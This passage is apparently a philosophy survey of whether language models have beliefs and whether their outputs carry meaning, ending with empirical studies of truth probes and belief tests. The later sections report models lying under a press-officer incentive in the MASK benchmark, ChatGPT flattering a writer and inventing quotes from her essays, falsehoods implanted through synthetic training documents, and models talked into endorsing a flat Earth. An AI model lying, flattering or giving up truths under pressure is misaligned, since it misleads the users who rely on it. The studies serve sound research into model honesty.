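Interpretationists can answer that a system has to be *interpretable*, whether or not anyone interprets it. A glider would cross the grid even if no one were watching. Keeling and Street illustrate the difference between being interpretable and merely being interpreted with the film *Cast Away*, in which a stranded man, Chuck, befriends a volleyball he names Wilson. If Chuck's brother joined him and each separately predicted what Wilson would do from its supposed moods, we would have no reason to expect their predictions to agree, because the ball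 moves only when something pushes it. But if two people predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request, they can check its reply, and anyone who was wrong will have to revise their view of it. The lawn also fails the test, since anyone who knows that grass wilts without water can predict its behaviour equally well without mentioning thirst.

This answers the charge that interpreters create the beliefs they attribute, but Searle's worry returns if two interpretations fit a system equally well. In principle, someone could take "Madrid" to stand for Seville and adjust the meanings of all the other words so that every true sentence stays true. In discussing Robert Williams's version of interpretationism, Chalmers notes that a familiar way to exclude such reinterpretations is to take some intentionality for granted. Frank Ramsey, for example, worked out people's degrees of belief by starting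 from their preferences. Searle could welcome this remedy, because it means that interpretation doesn't explain all aboutness. Dennett can instead accept that nothing settles some ties, as he did for Jones and the animals that looked like horses. There may then sometimes be no fact about exactly what a model or a person believes.

DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that the theory ascribes mental states to artificial systems too readily. Dennett accepts that even a thermostat belongs at the bottom of the scale of things that have beliefs. He thinks the case for attributing beliefs to a system grows stronger as the system becomes more complicated and harder to predict in other ways.

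### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that could hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. After each message from the user, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and returns the next line. It would talk as well as a person, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster. If he is right, a machine can converse well without having beliefs, however well attributing beliefs to it would explain what it says.

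Interpretationists often reply that nobody could build Block's machine. Even if there were only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible conversations of 100 words, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The same calculation shows that a language model isn't Block's machine, because it has far too few weights to store a reply to every conversation. It has to apply what it has learned in one context to others.

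However, Block's machine only has to be conceivable to count against interpretationism, because interpretationists claim to say what belief *is*. Cappelen and Dever avoid the problem by claiming only that behaviour is evidence of belief. An interpretationist could reply that the intelligence behind the machine's answers belongs to its programmers, whose beliefs explain why the list makes sense. This distinguishes the machine from a language model, since nobody wrote the model's answers in advance. But if the list had come about by pure chance, the interpretationist would have to either accept that the machine has beliefs or require that behaviour come about in the right way. The second option seems more reasonable, but it gives up the idea that behaviour is enough for belief, so researchers would also have to examine how a model produces its answers.

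### Interpreting a system that plays characters

Murray Shanahan and colleagues raise a different problem in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). In their example, a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it by asking questions. A person would have one object in mind throughout. But if the user regenerates the chatbot's final reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. So it may never have been thinking of any particular object. A model that writes private notes could settle on an object first, but the problem is more general. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot plays a character, and that it could have played many others. Congdon adds that a single prompt to act as a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, so he thinks "context-dependent prediction" is a more useful description.

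One answer is to stop looking for a single set of beliefs for the whole model. In a comment on a post by the blogger pauldfr, a reader called Simon proposes assigning beliefs to agents that are roughly as numerous as conversations. Chalmers similarly identifies what a user talks to with a *thread*, a series of model runs that each receive the conversation's history. Different machines may handle different runs. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which depends on hardware in several places around the world.

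Keeling and Street ask whether the character or something behind it has the beliefs. They imagine two friends playing *Dungeons & Dragons*, Roberta as a Ruthless Queen and Callum as a bard called Cadenza. Callum can predict Roberta's next line by attributing to the Queen a desire for order at court. But he can predict it equally well by attributing to Roberta a view of what the Queen is like and a wish to keep the game going. This second explanation also works when they stop to argue about the rules. An interpretationist should therefore count only Roberta and Callum as having minds, and not their characters.

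Keeling and Street deny that a chatbot is in Roberta's position, because they think there is no player behind its character. They note that several models may contribute to one conversation, and they cite research suggesting that, outside dialogue, a chatbot's underlying model produces text that psychological explanations don't fit. They conclude that the character is the best candidate for having beliefs, though not in every case. If a user types only "You are a pirate", the instruction may explain the clichés that follow without any appeal to beliefs. If a prompt suddenly changes everything the character says, one character may have replaced another.

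This answers Congdon's example, because the assistant and the villain can have opposite beliefs without either one changing its mind. But Keeling and Street may be too quick to rule out a player. Suppose a model playing a villain says that the culture ministry is in Seville, but still books the train to Madrid when the user really needs to get to the ministry. Attributing the belief that the ministry is in Madrid to something that persists through both roles would explain more than treating the villain and the assistant as separate believers. Whether interpretationists should attribute beliefs to the model, the character or both depends on how far the same information guides the system's behaviour across roles.

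## Whether a sentence can be true when nobody meant it

Someone who reads a model's sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" may want to know whether it is true without caring whether the model believes it. The sentence can be true only if it means something. Searle could allow that it does, even if the model means nothing by it. Some philosophers go further and deny that a model's sentences are true or false. Bender and Koller's 2020 objection concerned contact with the world. A newer argument relies mainly on intentions, so giving the model a camera wouldn't be enough to answer it.

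### The argument that a model's sentences say nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions.
2. Language models don't have intentions of the right kind.
3. So the outputs of language models are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example in which a woman called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." "Bat" could mean the animal or a cricket bat. Suppose Sita thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners will naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, which would make her sentence true. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what she said, even though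 a more charitable interpretation was available.

Other sentences leave more open. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" doesn't settle who was wearing whose glasses. "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old boy who is 130 cm tall, is true if the speaker is comparing him with other boys his age and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even unambiguous words depend on a speaker's intention for their ordinary meanings. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and people could have adopted any number of conventions for using them, so the speaker's intention has to select the conventions she is using. Their example is the sentence "There is something in the boot." In Canada a boot is something to wear, but in Britain it can also be the luggage space of a car. A speaker can't select conventions at will,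 since nobody in Toronto would understand that she was talking about a car.

Children can speak without thinking about conventions, so the intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require can be implicit: a person can have them without being able to put them into words. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to speak, she has implicitly intended to talk about an animal.

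They give several reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit intentions. Software splits text into tokens for efficiency, without regard to meaning. Networks of the same design can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the numbers they receive marks any of them as words. Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so the model could at most have implicit beliefs about which tokens go together. Software also picks each token partly at random from the likely ones. Sita may choose among several wordings too, but hers all express the same thought, whereas a model's options can lead to contradictory answers.

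Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how people learn things from chatbots by appealing to *ersatz meaning*, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker produced the text. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model outputs that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On this view, there is no fact about which sense of "bat" the output has. The user assumes that it is the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and false, and she gains a true belief from a sentence that expresses no claim. She can supply an ersatz meaning while knowing that there is no mind behind the text, so she doesn't have to be fooled by *linguistic pareidolia*, a term from *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* for the impression that there is a mind behind fluent text.

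This explanation makes it harder to say what is wrong with a false output. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* recounts that ChatGPT praised her work extravagantly and quoted lines it said had stuck with it, and Guinzburg pointed out that she hadn't written them. We would naturally complain that ChatGPT's statements about her essays were false, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to say that only her interpretation of them was false. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, worry that denying reference to a model's words could leave the truth of its output to competing interpreters. A fact-checker could still check the ordinary interpretation, so the problem is not decisive, but it gives us reason to examine the premises closely.

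### Whether "bat" is the same to a model whatever it means

Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the text is about animals or cricket. If so, nothing inside the model could determine which sense the word had in its output.

Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that older systems gave each word a single fixed vector, so "bank" had the same vector in texts about rivers and texts about money. Current models also start with a fixed vector for each token, but their later layers repeatedly mix in information from the surrounding words, so "bat" soon has one vector in a text about caves and another in a text about wickets. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić describe how training separates the senses of "racket". Predicting nearby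 words such as "tennis" and "serve" pushes its vector one way, while predicting "din" and "banging" pushes it another. They cite experiments in which models distinguished fine-grained senses of words.

A model therefore has states that differ with the sense of "bat" and affect what it produces next, much as Sita's two concepts do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that these states still aren't about bats, because any set of vectors fits many interpretations. They may be right, but their argument then rests on the general problem of what gives an internal state its content, rather than on the ambiguity of "bat". Function theorists and others have offered solutions to that problem.

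Their other reasons are also weaker than they look. One is that tokens often don't match words. Baggio and Murphy report that one tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". But speech doesn't come divided into words either. Stone and Stojnić point out that "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound the same, so a listener has to work out where the words begin and end. Another reason is that developers could have trained a similar network on proteins, but this tells us little about what a network encodes once trained on English.

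### Saying what one didn't mean

Stone and Stojnić reject the first premise for people as well as for models. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but instead says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." His sentence is false and he loses the point, although he never intended to say "rats". Or suppose a doctor accidentally sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm," which she meant for her child. If the nurse tests a patient at four, he can fairly say that he followed the message. This example is weaker evidence than the slip of the tongue, because the doctor did mean something by her words.

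On their account, which word a person has used depends on the process that produced it. Speakers draw on a mental store of words, and they can select the wrong one without noticing. The contestant selected "rats", so that is what he said. The same account can explain Sita's error, since she selected the word for the animal. Intention and selection usually agree, but the slip suggests that when they differ, selection determines which word was used. Stone and Stojnić think that models also select words with a suitable history in human speech. They conclude that a model's words have their ordinary meanings, whether or not the model means anything by them. They compare the model to a chess program, whose outputs are chess moves even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

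Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the contestant at least intended to speak English. The slip shows that not every word needs its own intention, but it doesn't show that words could have meaning if nobody had any intention at all. This leaves open how general the intention can be and whose it has to be.

Stone and Stojnić also argue that the rules of language settle much of what other philosophers leave to the speaker's intention. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". They still hear it that way even if the speaker explains that "her" was meant to refer to Thatcher. If the speaker's intention settled the matter, or if listeners simply looked for the most sensible interpretation, the sentence would sound fine.

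This is good evidence that rules restrict what a pronoun can refer to. But rules don't always leave only one possibility, and the sentence about the red glasses still seems open. Stone and Stojnić would say that such a sentence has several underlying structures, each of which settles who "she" is. Something must then determine which structure the producer used. In a model, only a feature of its internal processing could do that. The model may sometimes have no such feature, and its output would then be indeterminate. Grindrod, who also defends the meaningfulness of outputs, admits that much more work is needed on words such as "that". But an occasional indeterminate pronoun doesn't make "Madrid is the capital of Spain" meaningless.

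### What a word inherits from its history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two sources of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Ants happen to trace it in the sand, and a logic student called Luke sends it in a text message. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano comes from a sentence he read that made the same mistake, and it fits Gödel better. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano because his use of the name goes back, through other people's uses, to the man himself.

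Philosophers call this view *externalism* because it holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Luke can refer to Peano without any experience of him or any substantial true beliefs about him. Similarly, a person who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false if she points to an elm and calls it a beech. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text a model trains on has the same history as the sentence Luke read. If a model counts as part of the community that uses the name, its "Peano" refers to Peano too, even though it has only had contact with text.

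Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but reply that Kripke, one of its founders, also required an intention. If a woman hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark, her later uses refer to the aardvark, not the emperor. So Kripke thought that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. Philosophers call this *deferring* to other speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that such an intention may be necessary, but they think it can't be more demanding than the intentions a young child has, and they leave open whether a model can have it.

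A person who names an aardvark "Napoleon" starts a new use of an old name. When nobody starts a new use, it is not clear that anything more is needed than continuing the old one. Stone and Stojnić say that the aardvark's owner has created a new word with the same spelling. A model that uses "Napoleon" the way its training text does has not created a new word, but neither has a parrot that squawks "Napoleon". Those who think a model's outputs are meaningful therefore need to distinguish the model from the parrot.

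Grindrod offers two ways to do so. One comes from the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that each name belongs to a practice with its own body of information. *Producers* know the person or thing named and can add to the information. *Consumers* rely on what the producers have passed on, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that models are consumers, because they have absorbed the information that goes with a name and can rephrase it, expand on it and answer questions about it. The parrot has absorbed no such information. Evans also thought that a speaker must intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops this requirement.

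Grindrod's other approach uses Millikan's theory of functions. People keep reproducing a word because it has served both speakers and hearers, and a new use of the word is meaningful if this history helps to explain why it occurred. The history helps to explain a model's output, because training made the output depend on the factors that led people to use the word, but it doesn't explain the tracks in the sand, which spell "Peano" by coincidence. On this account, the model's words can have meaning even if none of its internal states are about anything. Grindrod adds that intentions may have been necessary to set up a linguistic convention without being necessary every time a person or a model follows it, so Searle could be right about how language began even if he is wrong to require an intention behind every meaningful use.

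Baggio and Murphy object that such histories suit names and words like "water" but not much else. "Democracy" doesn't trace back to an object, "here" depends on where the speaker is, and "us" depends on who the speaker has in mind. They also hold that people, not words, refer to things. They are right that history can't determine what "here" refers to in a chatbot's output. But a history of use might give "democracy" its meaning without leading back to any object, as Millikan's theory holds. Their first objection also doesn't apply to "Madrid" and "Spain", which are names.

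### The library that invents names

Some researchers compare language models to libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written without adding anything. Lederman and Mahowald develop this view, though they later raise a problem for it. Suppose a loose page from a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it. The name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, although nobody meant to make the copy.

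Models also produce sentences they can't have copied. To explain these, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces names in sentences with other names. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it is meaningful. The words get their meaning from earlier uses, and the program preserves the structure that makes them a sentence. Models do something similar on a larger scale, since they learn from intelligible text and reliably produce more of it. But if a program that picked words at random happened to produce a sensible sentence, Lederman and Mahowald think the words together would mean no more than the same marks formed by the wind.

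Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility. They imagine a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If people wrote the same strings in that language, a model trained on them would learn the same weights and give the same outputs. But those strings would be just as intelligible to the people who spoke the language, so the example doesn't remove intelligibility. An externalist should also expect this result. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone there knows chemistry, people think and talk as we once did, yet their word "water" refers to the other liquid. If the same thoughts can accompany different meanings in people, then the same weights can accompany different meanings in models.

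The library view has more trouble with new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for the person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, took part in the Reign of Terror and was executed. This is plausibly Robespierre, but the training text had probably never called him that, so the name had no earlier uses from which to take its reference. They also describe a harder task, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. They assume, without testing it, that models can do this.

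Lederman and Mahowald suggest, as the simplest explanation, that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. A defender of the library view would have to find a person whose intentions fixed the name's reference. That person could be the user, but they think the name would refer to Robespierre even if a random process had generated the request. It could be the reader, but readers can also find a sentence in marks left by the wind.

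*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that ChatGPT's sentences are true or false because its designers set out to build something that gives true answers. Likewise, a thermostat that displays 70.3 degrees can display a truth because its makers designed it to, and a bank's automatic message to "Samuel" refers to a particular customer, although no employee had him in mind. The essay rejects the idea that a model inherits references through chains of speakers, but it relies partly on ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is weak evidence.

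Lederman and Mahowald reply that two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful text. Stone and Stojnić point out that nobody designed the form and content of ChatGPT's replies to Guinzburg, whereas the makers of a thermostat decide what its numbers stand for. The designers' intentions might explain why ChatGPT's outputs count as English, but they seem too general to connect "Marion Starlight" with Robespierre.

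Stone and Stojnić think a text can be about someone without the writer intending it to be. Suppose a friend plays the same game and gives the same facts, but doesn't know French history well and has another revolutionary, Paul Barras, in mind. They say the friend's text is still about Robespierre, because the facts fit him. If they are right, the new name doesn't show that the model intended anything. One could also say that the friend has described Barras wrongly, so the example isn't conclusive. But whatever the name refers to, something in the model kept the description fitting one man from sentence to sentence, and an intention is one possible explanation.

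### Seventeen million lines of proof

Mathematicians have formal languages that avoid the ambiguities of English. One of them, Lean, lets a computer check every step of a proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, on 20 November 2026. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician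 outside the company, also confirmed the result by computer. Reading the proof at one line a second without stopping would take more than six months, so it is safe to assume that no person meant each line in the way that Sita meant her remark about the bat.

Each line nevertheless has a definite meaning. If a symbol in Lean has more than one use, fixed rules determine which one applies, or the checker rejects the line. The idea of ersatz meaning doesn't fit this case well. The user who asked about flying mammals chose the interpretation that made the answer useful to her, but a reader of the proof has no such choice and can't make an invalid step valid by interpreting it charitably.

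Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply with their argument about the word "and". An electrical circuit that switches on its output only when both inputs are on can follow the logical rules for "and" without expressing anything. Similarly, a checker establishes only that the marks in a file follow certain rules. Somebody has to give the marks an interpretation before they can state a truth about prime numbers.

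This is correct, and in the case of Lean, people did so by writing the definitions on which the proof relies. Someone must also make sure that the theorem stated in Lean is the one Riemann conjectured, because the checker would also accept a valid proof of a different theorem. Human intentions therefore determine the definitions, the choice of theorem and the decision to treat the file as Lean, but no separate intention is needed for each of the 17 million lines.

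Searle would rightly say that the standard is derived, since it comes from the people who made the language. But it depends far less on what anyone wants than the vending machine's standard, which changed when its owners wanted different coins. Once the definitions are fixed, neither Alpöge nor Anthropic can make an invalid step valid by wanting it to be.

The case counts against the first premise of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument, because Claude's lines have a definite meaning whether or not Claude intended anything. They could weaken the premise to require only that *somebody* intends the file to be in Lean. But if one decision to use Lean can give meaning to millions of lines that nobody has thought about individually, a user who asks a question in English may also give the answer its meaning, at least where its words aren't ambiguous.

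The correctness of a proof doesn't depend on where it came from, so none of this settles whether Claude had any thoughts about prime numbers. If ants had traced the same lines in the sand and someone had typed them into a computer, the checker would have accepted them, and the Riemann hypothesis would be just as firmly proved. The checker also evaluates every step correctly, though few people would say that it thinks about mathematics. But ants would never produce such a proof, and we still need to explain how Claude helped to find it. The best explanation may be that Claude had beliefs about which approaches would work and intentions to pursue them. Testing that explanation requires evidence about what happens inside a model and how it behaves when circumstances change, which the finished proof doesn't provide.

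## Evidence on whether language models have beliefs

To find out whether a model has beliefs, researchers study what happens inside it and how its answers change with the circumstances. A person's behaviour is often enough to show what they believe. If a woman can choose between a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a dollar if her train is late, her choice shows which she thinks is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model can't receive the dollar and might not care about it anyway. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model and restart it in exactly the same state, none of which they can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the model's output.

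### Four conditions

They propose four conditions for calling such a state belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: the state should usually mark true sentences as true on subjects the model ought to know about. Researchers can test this with settled facts, such as which countries cities are in.
- *Coherence*: its verdicts should fit together. If it marks "Madrid is in Spain" as true, it should mark "Madrid is not in Spain" as false.
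- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state should work for different subjects. Researchers can learn to read it from sentences about cities and then try sentences about plants.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the state. If researchers alter it so that it marks "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, the model should give worse advice about rain.

No single condition is enough to show that a model's internal state is a belief. A state that accurately separates true sentences from false ones might be tracking popularity, because on any list of settled facts, the true sentences are also the ones that most Westerners accept and that anyone can verify online. Coherence doesn't rule this out, and even the sentences that are true in a detailed novel fit together. Testing whether the model uses the state to guide its output is harder than it looks, because a model trying to deceive people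 needs true beliefs as much as one trying to inform them. Researchers have to know roughly what a model is doing before they can predict how a false belief would change its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein connect accuracy with Davidson's principle of charity, but an interpretationist could drop the uniformity condition, because it concerns how a system stores its beliefs. They admit including it partly for practical reasons. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject might have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could hardly read them. Searle could accept that a model met all four conditions and still deny that it believed anything, because none of the conditions requires consciousness.

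### Reading true and false from activations

The usual tool is a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts whether a sentence is true from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes the sentence. A researcher labels many sentences true or false, gives them to the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict her labels from those numbers alone. Since the probe never receives the sentences, it can succeed on new ones only if the activations vary with truth, or with something that accompanies truth in her examples.

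Suppose a layer had only two activations, *a* and *b*, instead of thousands. Training might settle on the score 2*a* − *b*, which the probe turns into a probability:

probability of "true" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(2*a* − *b*))

If "Madrid is in Spain" produces *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5, the score is 2.5 and the probability is 0.92. If "Madrid is in Peru" produces *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 1.9, the score is −1.5 and the probability is 0.18. Researchers call such a combination a *truth direction* because true sentences lie further along it than false ones.

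In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched for a truth direction without labels by looking for coherent verdicts. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on labelled sentences and reported high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that neither method worked well on sentences containing "not". Azaria and Mitchell's sentences had all been affirmative, like "Penguins can fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about chance, even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences. Millière and Buckner suggest that such probes had learned to detect something like simple, affirmative sentences of the kind found on Wikipedia.

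Marks and Tegmark had more success with later probes, finding a direction in larger models that carried over from one set of sentences to another. Altering activations along it could change whether a model called a sentence true. But the best direction for affirmative sentences about cities seemed to differ from the best one for negated sentences. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a proposed solution by Bürger and colleagues, who found two directions. One separates true from false sentences in general, while the other also depends on whether the sentence is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could easily pick up a mixture of the two, which would explain the earlier failures.

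Even a perfect probe would not show that the state it reads is *supposed* to be true. The height of a river carries information about rainfall upstream and determines how fast a mill wheel turns. If a dam bursts on a dry day, the river rises without any rain, but this is not an error. Millière and Buckner similarly argue that reading a model's state and showing that the model relies on it don't establish that the state can be correct or incorrect. That requires a theory of what the state is for, such as one based on its history of selection.

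Once researchers have such a theory, probes become more useful. In Millière and Buckner's example, a model wrongly gives a singular subject a plural verb. Researchers can check whether its activations encoded the subject as plural and, if so, edit them to encode it as singular. If the model then produces the right verb, the misrepresentation probably caused the error. The same method might show that a model named the wrong capital because of a false internal state. That would help a function theorist explain the error, but it wouldn't satisfy a normativist who requires a genuine "ought".

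### Training a model to believe a falsehood

Researchers can try to give a model a new belief, rather than look for one it already has, and see what else changes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 falsehoods, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One falsehood was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They tried three methods, mostly on Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B: stating the falsehood in the model's instructions, editing the weights that link the relevant ideas, and training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented the falsehood as true. They mixed 40,000 ordinary web pages into the training documents so that the model wouldn't bring up the topic in unrelated conversations.

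To see how widely the model applied the falsehood, the researchers gave it tasks that were only indirectly related. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. Models that had received the falsehood through instructions or documents generally used it in these tasks, though less often when it was absurd. Inserting the falsehood by editing the model's weights directly worked poorly.

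Slocum and colleagues challenged the models by telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what they actually believed. They also had another model argue against the falsehood for four turns. Models that had only received instructions often stopped asserting the falsehood, while those trained on documents usually kept asserting it and sometimes argued back with details from the invented documents. Letting a trained model reason for longer made little difference. In one case the model's output mentioned that people commonly recommend 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

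Slocum and colleagues tested whether the trained models were pretending by telling a model without this training to pretend that a falsehood was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, so pretence alone doesn't seem to explain the trained models' persistence. But some of the absurd falsehoods produced mixed results. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

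An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the falsehoods came from documents or instructions, even though models often abandoned those that came only from instructions. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true claims and 20 false ones and trained probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about recent events before then. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have detected traces of those words, so the results don't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods the probes identified.

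These results support interpretationists, because someone who attributes to the model the belief that cakes bake at 450°F can predict its oven code, its budget and its replies to objections. The results also meet the anti-normativist's demand for a state that affects more than one answer. Function theorists should be more cautious, because the state that led the model to predict "450" was doing what the added training selected it for. They could still call the state false if it took over the function of getting facts right, which earlier reward training had given to states of its kind, but the experiment doesn't test this. The results wouldn't change Searle's view, because rewriting the rulebook in the Chinese room would change the man's answers about ovens, budgets and safety together without giving him a belief about cakes.

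### What a model holds and what it says

A false statement can be a mistake or a lie, and a test that only counts false answers doesn't distinguish them. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, try to do so in models. They ask a model about a fact three times in a neutral way, and if the answer is yes or no, they also ask two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count the answer as the model's belief. They also give the model an incentive to say something false, for example by instructing it to act as the press officer of a company that the truth would embarrass. If its statement then contradicts its neutral answers, they count it as a lie. If the neutral answers disagree with one another, they record that the model has no belief and don't count a lie.

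*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in the benchmark's 1,500 examples, including requests to continue a draft containing falsehoods, make up statistics, or stand by a falsehood the model has already produced. Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of the examples. Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. A more lasting result may be that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Larger models also gave consistent neutral answers more often.

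Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it isn't under pressure, so their benchmark can't show that this answer is a belief. Their definition of lying requires an intention to deceive, but they build that intention into the situations instead of checking for it. A critic can say that a neutral question and a press officer's instructions are just two contexts in which the model produces different text.

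To support their interpretation, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o a follow-up question that removed the pressure, and its reports of having lied agreed with their classification 84% of the time. This is some evidence that the model had the truth available when it made the original statements. But a model that had only read the conversation could also point out the falsehood, so these reports don't show that GPT-4o registered the falsehood while producing it. A reliable probe could help by reading the activations as the model produces the false sentence.

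The results give some support to attributing beliefs to something behind the character a chatbot plays, since a model can state a falsehood as the press officer and return to the truth when the role ends. The support would be stronger if the model also acted on the truth while playing the press officer, for instance by keeping accurate figures in a private file. A commitment theorist would say that storing the right answer isn't enough, and that what matters is whether anyone can hold the model to the false claim it made as the press officer.

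### Whether any belief is safe from argument

People give up some beliefs easily, such as the belief that a friend still lives in Germany, but hardly anyone would give up the belief that 2 + 2 = 4. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) call beliefs of the second sort core beliefs. On their account, a belief is core because much else depends on it, not because it is certain. They expected a system with core beliefs to keep them even when it couldn't answer an argument against them, much as a person who can't refute a sceptic still believes that she has hands.

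They tested this by trying to persuade models that the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, evolution is false, 2 + 2 = 5 and Barcelona is the capital of Spain. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model merely repeats its training data and so knows nothing, used the model's concessions against it, and criticised its way of arguing, but offered no evidence for the false claims. They counted a model as giving in if it either endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement.

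Sokol and colleagues tested eight models in the autumn of 2025. All of them gave in, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to the relationship were enough. DeepSeek Reasoner, asked to take a risk instead of hiding behind its training data, declared that the Earth is flat. GPT-4o went on to describe a sun circling overhead like a lamp. In February 2026 the researchers tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some resisted the emotional appeals and rejected the premises of the arguments, but the researchers eventually got all eight to give in. Typically a model first conceded that its confidence was only a product of its training, and then that it couldn't rule out the particular falsehood.

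These results don't show that models believe nothing firmly. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving in if it did so even once, but they don't report how often it happened. They also treat suspending judgement like endorsing a falsehood, although people can suspend judgement about things they normally believe firmly, as many philosophy students have done about the external world during a seminar. They didn't test people in the same conversations for comparison. They recorded only what the models said, so a model could count as giving in even if it was merely humouring the user and would still have acted on the truth.

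The experiment is more informative about commitment. Sokol and colleagues found that models held their position while they had a rebuttal and withdrew when they ran out. On Brandom's view, a speaker who can't meet a challenge may lose her entitlement to a claim, so withdrawing isn't always a fault. But the argument that a model merely repeats its training data counts equally against everything it says. People don't normally change their answer about the capital of Spain because of such a general doubt, and a speaker who does isn't standing by her claims. The improvement between the two groups of models therefore matters on Brandom's view. Searle would consider neither the models' withdrawal nor their resistance relevant.

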